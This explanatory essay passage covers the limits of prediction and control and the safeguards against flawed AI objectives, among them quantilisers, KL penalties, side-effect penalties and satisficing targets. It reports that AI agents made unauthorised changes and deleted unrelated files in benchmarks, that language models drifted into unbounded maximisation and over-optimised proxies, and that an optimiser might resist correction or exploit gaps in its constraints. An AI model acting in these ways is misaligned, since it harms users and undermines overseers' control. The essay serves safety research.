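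In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", and that people are already close to the limit this sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They consider existing tests of persuasion weak evidence of danger, because the most that people stood to lose was something like a £20 bonus that went to charity. They add that controlling AI systems will be easier if those systems never become much more capable than people who use AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both their scepticism about superintelligence and their view that control is enough without making the systems' goals safe.

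The best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people, and it is still unclear whether AI will surpass them. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten predicted that the answer would be clear within two years. Even a system that never forecasts better than people may plan better, because it can make many more forecasts. One AI forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

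### Correcting errors before they grow

Controlling a system can require less foresight than forecasting it. Suppose someone balances a broom on one hand, and errors in its position double every second. If they plan ten seconds of hand movements and then shut their eyes, a starting error of 1 mm grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, to about a metre. If they instead look and correct the position to within 1 mm every tenth of a second, the error grows by a factor of only 2^0.1, or 7 per cent, between corrections, and never exceeds about 1.07 mm.

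Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, then aim for a ramp that scores points and brings the ball back. Each catch wipes out the accumulated error. Heninger takes this to show that players have to avoid the chaotic parts of the board. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replies that control usually means avoiding them, and that how many points a player can score can't be inferred from the 12-bounce limit on prediction. The commenter is right about this. Chaos also wouldn't prevent a player with a flawed objective from getting a high score by opening the machine and changing the display.

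The same commenter argues that speed, foresight and force can substitute for one another. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fast controllers can confine it even if they aren't very sophisticated. An upside-down pendulum will stay upright without any sensing if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects to the argument from chaos on the grounds that if chaos made planning impossible for an AI system, it would make planning impossible for people too. The argument therefore holds only if people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. That would be very hard to show, and steady progress in science counts against it. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

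Intelligence can't make up for every disadvantage. Another commenter on the pinball post points out that a perfect Go player would still lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. An AI system without good sensors, tools or access to the relevant facts is at a similar disadvantage. A counterargument is that an AI system only has to outperform people, not overcome the physical limits on prediction, and that developers are already giving these systems more of these resources.

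### What a controller has to sense

A controller can correct errors along the way only if it gets information fast enough. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum rate in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* If an error grows by a factor of λ at every step, the controller needs at least log₂ λ bits per step, and the bits needed for errors in independent directions add up. When the error doubles every second, so does the range of possible positions, and one yes-or-no answer per second is just enough to halve it again. An error that grows fivefold at each bounce, as the pinball's does, requires at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce.

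A controller cannot compensate for measurements that carry less information than this minimum, however clever it is. It may need more than the minimum if it is usually almost exactly right but occasionally far off, because rare large errors can dominate the average squared error. The result applies to linear systems, but *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (2020) derives a similar minimum for chaotic ones. To hold a chaotic system near a single repeating orbit, the controller needs information equal to the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors, averaged over the steps of the orbit.

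A camera pointed at a broom can easily supply the few bits per second required. This requirement is harder to meet when results arrive late or instruments don't measure what matters. If an error in economic policy doubles every month and statistics come out every three months, the error grows eightfold between reports, however detailed the reports are.

### Enough different responses

A controller also needs a wide enough range of actions. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby gave the example of a photographer who has to produce negatives of uniform density and sharpness from 20 kinds of scene. If each kind of scene needs its own camera setting, the photographer needs 20 settings. With only five, there will be at least four different kinds of negative.

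Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this. If the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes, a regulator with *r* responses to *d* disturbances can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *d*/*r*. No invention can get round the law, because it follows from counting how many different outcomes there must be.

Ashby's law of requisite variety also limits how much disturbance a controller can counteract in a given time. One of his exercises describes a ship whose crew can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and choose one of 50 rudder positions every second. These controls carry at most about 6.3 bits per second, so the crew can't fully counteract gusts, traffic and shoals if the responses they require exceed that rate.

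The law's main qualification, which people often omit, is that the surroundings may absorb some disturbances, as thick walls do for a house (Principia Cybernetica Web, *The Law of Requisite Variety*). A bacterium can only move about randomly more often or less often, but this is normally enough for it to find food and escape poisons. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that variety includes speed as well as strength, and that only the responses a system uses count. A heater that could warm the room but switches on too late doesn't control the temperature.

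Ashby concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", because one person can produce only one person's variety of responses. An AI system that can run thousands of copies of itself and write new tools can produce many more responses. Ashby's law may therefore restrain such a system less than the people who oversee it.

### When an agent must contain a model of the world

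A controller may not need to understand what it controls. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator has a fixed response to each situation. That response could be the same in every situation. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, but these beliefs may be trivial.

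Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes nearly optimal decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

Experimenters can infer such a model from an agent's decisions. Suppose the agent should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50 per cent. The experimenters announce that they will make it rain with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent starts to carry an umbrella at *q* = 0.375, the natural chance of rain must be 20 per cent, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. By varying many such interventions, the experimenters can work out which variables affect which.

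The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, and it lets the agent know which change has occurred. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a doctor only assesses patients' risk. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this last assumption.

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that change their environment. It assumes a finite world with fixed rules, where the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The agent must also be good at achieving goals made up of many sub-goals in sequence.

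Suppose a robot has a sticky button that works on 30 per cent of presses. An experimenter asks it to press the button 100 times and lets it choose whether its goal is for the button to work at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A competent robot chooses "more" when *k* is 29 or less and "at most" when *k* is 30 or more. Its choices therefore reveal its estimate of the button's reliability.

If *P* is the true probability that an action has a certain result, this method recovers it with an error of at most

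√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here *n* is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle, and the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For the button, with *n* = 201 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 5 percentage points. In simulations with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random.

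Richens and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee that an agent will succeed at long, varied tasks in a domain whose workings nobody can feasibly learn. The agent would have to learn as it went, only as fast as the world responds. This partly supports the sceptics, but an agent can know the probabilities without knowing what will happen, as someone knows that a coin is fair. Their theorem also measures success relative to the best possible agent, so it does not limit what that agent could achieve.

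The theorem doesn't apply to every dangerous optimiser either. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results needs no model of this kind. An agent with one narrow goal may also need to know very little. If one action leads to chaos and another always earns the highest reward, the agent can learn to take the second without learning anything about the first.

### Which plans the limits hinder

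Limits on prediction hinder plans most when they have to work the first time. Suppose a plan has ten steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time. If one failure ruins everything, the plan works only 35 per cent of the time. If the planner notices each failure and can try every step up to three times, the plan works 99 per cent of the time. A long plan can therefore be reliable if feedback comes quickly and mistakes are reversible.

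Long social plans are harder because people react and opponents adapt. Someone who tries to seize power and fails will probably not get a second attempt under the same conditions. But many attempts to influence people can be repeated. If a message changes the behaviour of one person in a hundred, a system that sends it to a million people changes the behaviour of about 10,000 without having to predict which ones. It can then compare thousands of versions and keep the best. The unpredictability of brains may protect a particular person from precise control, but it protects a population much less from a system that adjusts its campaign based on the results.

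Feedback also corrects only what the optimiser measures. A program that sets traffic lights only for cars can succeed without predicting how long pedestrians will wait, so unpredictability doesn't protect them. A plan that fails can still do great harm, as the campaign against sparrows did.

The same limits make it harder to guarantee in advance that an AI system is safe. If errors double every second, a guarantee covering ten seconds without correction has to allow for errors about a thousand times larger than those at the start. A guarantee must also hold for every plan the system might choose, because the system could do harm with just one that works. Richens and colleagues note that several proposals for safe AI rely on an accurate predictive model of the system and its environment, and that AI systems may become capable faster than people can learn such models.

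One proposal is to extract the model from the AI system itself, since a theorem guarantees that the extracted model becomes more accurate as the system gets better at long tasks. That could help with common events, but the guarantee is weak for rare ones. Suppose an action has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. Even if the system performs optimally on goals with 201 sub-goals, the theorem allows an error of about one in 1,000, ten times the chance itself, so the extracted model could put the chance of disaster at zero.

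## Limiting harm from what the objective leaves out

Nobody can list everything people value or guarantee what a capable optimiser will do, so designers also need ways to limit the damage from a flawed objective. Each safeguard below involves a trade-off and depends on people knowing something about what the objective omits.

### Revising the objective in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled a recommendation service that got better before it got worse, so its designers could have stepped in. They also studied a version in which the designers return at regular intervals and either give the optimiser a new objective or switch it off.

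In the worst case this achieves nothing, because an optimiser could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score before the first check. The only safe choice is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for a rewarded one. The designers can then guarantee an improvement, at least for a while, by rewarding the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource.

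In the service, these are the attributes with the lowest levels. Revenue and engagement are lowest at the start, so the designers are right to reward them. Once all four attributes are at 5, no exchange between them helps, and the designers should switch the optimiser off.

The checks also have to be repeated soon enough. Suppose the two rewarded attributes rise by 0.1 a week, and one check happens just before they reach 5. If the next check is four weeks later, the total will have fallen from 20 to 19.9. If it is 20 weeks later, the rewarded attributes will be at 7 and the others at 1, and the total will be back at 16, where it started.

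The guarantee also requires that the optimiser doesn't stop people from changing its objective. Cross and colleagues warn that a maximiser might try to get round a correction. The designers also need to see the omitted attributes, because the score keeps rising even as those attributes get worse. It helps to keep a few measures out of the objective and use them only as checks, since optimising a measure can make it less informative.

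Developers of language models revise their objectives in rounds, each time collecting new human judgements of the model's latest answers, retraining the reward model and optimising again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four such rounds on a small language model, using a much larger reward model instead of people to supply the judgements. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, especially when they trained each new reward model on the data from all earlier rounds. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

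Restarting from the original language model in each round was the most robust choice. When Wolf and colleagues built on the previous round's model, it often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Revising an objective therefore doesn't automatically undo what an optimiser learned from the old one. The experiment couldn't test what happens when judges overlook something, because their stand-in's preferences were correct by definition.

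### Optimising less strongly

A designer who can't revise the objective frequently can instead make the optimiser weaker. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information about people's values the designer can convey, an agent with a suitable objective within that limit and a suitable strength of optimisation does better than one that knows nothing about those values. They call this Goldilocks' law. Its one condition is that the best policies available to the uninformed agent sometimes differ in how good they really are, so that the objective can be used to choose between them.

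In the theorem, the optimiser trades its score against staying close to some baseline behaviour. It ends up taking each action *a* with a probability proportional to

*D*(*a*) × e^(λ × score of *a*),

where *D*(*a*) is how often the baseline takes that action and λ is the strength of optimisation.

In the earlier railway example, the three safe settings have true values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the collision has a true value of 0, but the faulty objective scores the collision at 1. Suppose ordinary operators choose each safe setting 33 per cent of the time and the collision 1 per cent of the time.

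| Strength λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.16 |

Moderate optimisation mostly moves the choice from the poorer safe settings to the best one. Strong optimisation finds the collision.

The theorem proves that a good strength exists without giving its value, and some objectives have none. If operators chose all four settings equally often, the average true value would start at 0.5 and fall as soon as optimisation began. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar example. With a proxy that overrated rare bad outputs, the true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 under moderate optimisation, then fell. With a proxy whose error lay close to ordinary behaviour, the true reward fell from the start, and one limited method ended with a true reward of 0.04 and a proxy score of 0.87.

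*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists two further possibilities, that the true reward rises throughout or that it falls first and rises later. A designer can find out which case applies by having people rate a sample of results at several strengths of optimisation. If even the lightest optimisation lowers their ratings, the objective probably needs to change.

Marklund and colleagues point out that weakening the optimiser as a safeguard also limits the good it can do, which matters most when people want a system to find solutions that nobody has thought of.

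### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit, the quantiliser. It scores the actions people might ordinarily take, then picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. Its main guarantee is that the expected harm from using it is at most 1/*q* times that from ordinary behaviour, according to *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked.

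Suppose people would ordinarily pick from 1,000 plans with equal probability, and one plan causes a disaster with a harm of 1. Ordinary behaviour has an expected harm of 0.001. If the objective ranks the disastrous plan first, a maximiser always chooses it. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 picks at random from the top ten plans, so it chooses the disaster one time in ten, for an expected harm of 0.1. Its expected harm can't be higher than that, because it makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as under ordinary behaviour.

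A harm of 0.1 may still be far too much, and the guarantee covers only a single choice. If a quantiliser makes 100 decisions like this one, it can cause ten disasters on average, compared with 0.1 for ordinary behaviour. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilisers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected value.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much the score can underestimate an action. Without that limit, unmeasured benefits can offset unmeasured harm in the ordinary average. If 999 of the plans each bring an unmeasured benefit of 1 and the last does harm of 999, the average is zero and ordinary behaviour looks harmless. But if the harmful plan is among the top ten, the quantiliser's expected result is 0.9 − 99.9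 = −99.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with faulty scores. In one, a program had to make a one-legged robot hop forwards, but its score measured how far the robot leaned, so a maximiser made the robot fall over. In another, a maximiser playing video pinball trapped the ball between two bumpers for ever. Quantilisers did better than maximisers in all three tasks. A strict quantiliser also did much better at hopping than imitating the human players did, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so it was a poor guide to where the method would help.

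### When the ordinary behaviour is itself a guess

All of these limits depend on a description of ordinary behaviour, which in practice often comes from a model trained to imitate people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most developers who train language models on human preferences penalise the model for moving away from a reference model.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a penalty may constrain an advanced system very little in new situations. The penalty is roughly the number of bits of evidence that would distinguish the optimiser's behaviour from the imitation's. Suppose a trusted administrator would delete a company's records with a probability of one in a trillion. If the imitation matched that probability, an optimiser that was certain to delete them would incur a penalty of log₂ 10¹²,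 or about 40 bits. But an imitation trained without examples of this situation can't estimate the probability so precisely, and might put it at one in 1,000. The penalty would then be only about 10 bits, so a 20-bit limit meant to prevent the deletion would allow it.

More training data helps surprisingly little. In the theorem, the optimiser can wait for any event that has never happened before and is simple to describe, and then pursue its objective almost without restraint. Such events become rarer as data accumulate, but the safe limit grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound.

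The theorem is about an idealised imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the data, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. But they found that a real language model, Mixtral, did not readily rule out simple behaviours, and that an optimiser constrained to stay close to it exploited this, with bad but not catastrophic results. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which would avoid the problem in theory but currently needs too much computation to test. Until someone finds a practical version, a designer can at least have the system hand unfamiliar situations over to a person.

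### Penalising side effects

Designers may not know what they have left out, but they can still design the optimiser to change as little as possible. If the optimiser in the recommendation service has to leave diversity and well-being at 6, it can raise revenue and engagement only to 3.7 each, for a total of 19.5, and every gain in score is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds generally, but the optimiser needs information about which attributes to leave unchanged.

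Penalizing all changes avoids the need to list the harmful ones. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts from the score a multiple of the distance between the actual state and a baseline state. If the penalty is 5 points for each broken object, a robot won't smash a vase to save time worth 1 point, but it will break eggs to make an omelette worth 50. The multiplier must be small enough that the robot still makes the omelette and large enough that it doesn't break the vase.

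The baseline is harder to choose than it seems:

- If the baseline is the starting state, the optimiser has a reason to prevent changes that other people cause. In one simulation, a robot moves a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it.
- If the baseline is what would have happened without the optimiser, it may undo its own good work. A robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then puts it back, because without the robot the vase would have broken.
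- If the baseline is what would have happened without the latest action only, the optimiser has no reason to undo its work, but a simple comparison misses delayed effects. A vase that the robot has just put on the belt is still intact.

Krakovna and colleagues deal with the delay by simulating what would happen from both states if the robot did nothing more. They also had to change how they measured distance, because a penalty for making the baseline unreachable is equally large whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred. They replaced it with the average loss in the robot's ability to reach all the other possible states. With both changes, the robot avoided all the bad behaviours they tested for, though only in tiny simulated worlds.

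Interdependence makes the penalty much harder to apply outside such worlds, because nearly every action changes something far away. The simulation used to detect delayed effects also needs a model of the system, so it misses any side effect that travels along a link the model lacks. Whether an effect is positive or negative can even depend on when the simulation stops. In the earlier three-species case, the third species declined at first but gained in the long run. Doing nothing isn't always neutral either. If a program that runs a city's traffic lights stops acting, the lights stay as they are and the streets jam.

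Asking what the user has permitted is often easier than defining "no effect". *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) takes this approach with AI agents that use office software. Across 201 tasks and 11 leading models, the agents made changes the user hadn't authorised in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of runs that achieved the goal. Such changes were most common when instructions were ambiguous. They were also more common when one piece of data depended on another or when several tools were linked, as one would expect if agents overlook interdependence.

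*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that write and run code, calls this pattern "harmful success". An agent does what the user asked but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. The user is reassured to see the task finished, so the harm is noticed only if someone compares the whole system before and after, including the parts that the task didn't mention.

### Aiming for enough

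Many needs can be met with a limited amount. People need salt and sleep, for example, but too much of either does harm. A designer can give the optimiser a target for each need and no reward for exceeding it.

Suppose the recommendation service has to bring revenue and engagement to 5 and keep them there. If it wastes nothing, diversity and well-being also settle at 5, although the objective mentions neither, and the total is 20. With targets of 7, both would drop to 1. Modest targets can therefore protect attributes that nobody listed, but the service gives up the revenue it could have earned beyond 5.

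An optimiser that has reached its targets may still act in extreme ways to make sure it keeps them. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier argument that making the highest possible reward nearly certain over the long term would require extensive control over anything that threatens that reward, including people. Limits on time and resources can reduce this danger.

Language models don't always keep to such targets. In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose published BioBlue, a set of simple, long-running simulations in which a model has to keep one or more quantities near a target or balance several goals. The models often did well at first, showing that they understood the task, then drifted into maximising a single quantity without limit. A short test would have missed this failure. A quantity that passes its target and keeps growing is the warning sign. These were older models, and the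 tests don't show how often today's agents drift.

When the needs conflict, someone also has to decide what counts as balance. *Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) describes a shopper who can afford ten apples, five apples and five oranges, or one apple and nine oranges, and who refuses to compare the two fruits. None of these baskets beats another on both counts, so optimisation provides no way to choose between them. A rule such as "always help the need that is furthest below its target" would settle the choice, but it is a value judgement, and the people affected should be able to dispute it.

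### Small steps and more than one decision-maker

Ecologists have long had to manage systems they can't model well. In the 1970s C. S. Holling and colleagues developed adaptive management, which treats each policy as an experiment. Managers write down the predictions of several rival models, act, monitor the result, and revise both the models and the policy.

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used competing models to set hunting rules for mallards since 1995. Biologists disagreed about whether hunting adds to natural deaths or mostly replaces them, so the service kept models of both kinds and compared their predictions with a yearly count of the birds. If managers trust two models equally, and the new count is three times as likely under the first as under the second, their trust shifts to 75 per cent in the first and 25 per cent in the second. They can set a sensible limit on hunting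 before the dispute is settled.

This takes patience and money, and managers have to be willing to learn from policies that may turn out badly. The ecologist Carl Walters reported in 1997 that most of the river and coastal projects he had helped plan never led to a large experiment. Monitoring can also disturb what it measures. In an example from Carissimo and Korecki, someone weighs fish to find the heaviest, but the stress of being weighed makes some eat more and others lose weight.

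Small steps protect people only if the damage appears before it becomes irreversible. If a fishery raises its catch by 10 per cent a year and a decline takes three years to show up in the counts, the catch will be 33 per cent higher by the time anyone notices.

The political scientist James Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with a case where the delay was about a century. In the late 18th century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to manage forests for a steady yield of timber. They cleared mixed woodland and planted straight rows of same-age trees of a single species, often Norway spruce. Villagers lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the foresters' tables.

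The first crop of spruce grew very well, partly because it lived off the rich soil the old forest had left behind. The second crop often did much worse, and the uniform stands were more vulnerable to storms and pests. The plan had damaged even the timber yield it was meant to increase. Foresters later put up nest boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace some of what had disappeared. Closer monitoring of the timber wouldn't have revealed the damage in time, but monitoring the soil as well might have.

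Scott concludes that planners should take small steps, prefer reversible ones, and expect surprises. His book is a collection of failures, so it can't show how often large plans fail. But the forestry case shows why treating every forest the same way at once is risky.

Several decision-makers can reduce this risk if their mistakes are independent. If each of five forest owners has a 10 per cent chance of choosing a ruinous method, the chance that all five do so is one in 100,000. If all five follow the same textbook, that chance is 10 per cent. A company that asks five copies of one AI model to check each other's work has the same problem. Separate decision-makers also duplicate effort and coordinate poorly on problems that cross borders, such as epidemics.

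### Changing who sets the goal

The foresters' narrow goal came from the state, which wanted revenue from timber. Schmachtenberger thinks that better metrics can't solve this kind of problem, and that people need to change the institutions that reward narrow goals. He wants wisdom and restraint to guide what powerful systems optimise, and wants institutions that consider effects on the whole.

A critic can fairly object that this is not a procedure, because it doesn't tell an organisation that fights hunger what to do when its donors count meals. If the donors also count healthy soil, they have added another metric. If they leave the decision to a wise board, they need a way to choose its members and to notice when its judgement is poor.

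There are procedures for narrower versions of the problem. One is legal liability, which can change a firm's choice without giving it better values or a longer list of metrics. In the earlier example, a dirty process earned a firm $3 million more than a clean one and did $50 million of damage to other people. If a court can make the firm pay for the damage, the clean process has the higher expected profit as long as the firm thinks its chance of having to pay is above 6 per cent.

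But liability works only when someone can recognise the harm and trace it to its source, and when the firm can afford to pay. It is much less help with damage that nobody has thought to look for, which worries Schmachtenberger most. His proposal is best understood as an argument for giving people outside the optimising organisation the power to investigate and stop it. How they should use that power is still an open question.

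### Fitting the safeguard to the gap

The right safeguard depends mainly on how much the designers know about what their objective omits. Suppose a city wants a program to set its traffic lights to maximize the flow of cars.

The city already knows that pedestrians have to wait, and it can measure how long, so it should add a limit on waiting times to the objective and aim for adequate traffic flow rather than the maximum. The council should decide in public how many minutes of walking are worth a minute of driving, because that is a question of values.

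Other effects may be unknown at first but quick to appear, such as ambulances getting stuck at a junction. For these, the city can change a few streets at a time, listen to complaints and revise the objective every few weeks. It should also keep the old timings and make sure its staff can always restore them.

Slow or irreversible effects need more caution, because a revision may come too late. If faster roads gradually drive shops out of business, the street may not recover even if the city restores the old signal timings. The city could limit the program to timings close to those engineers have used before, and leave some districts under separate management for comparison. Neither measure would help much if the old timings were already harming the shops.

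A penalty on side effects works well for tasks with a clear boundary, such as editing one timetable and nothing else. It works poorly for controlling traffic lights, because their purpose is to change how people move through the city.
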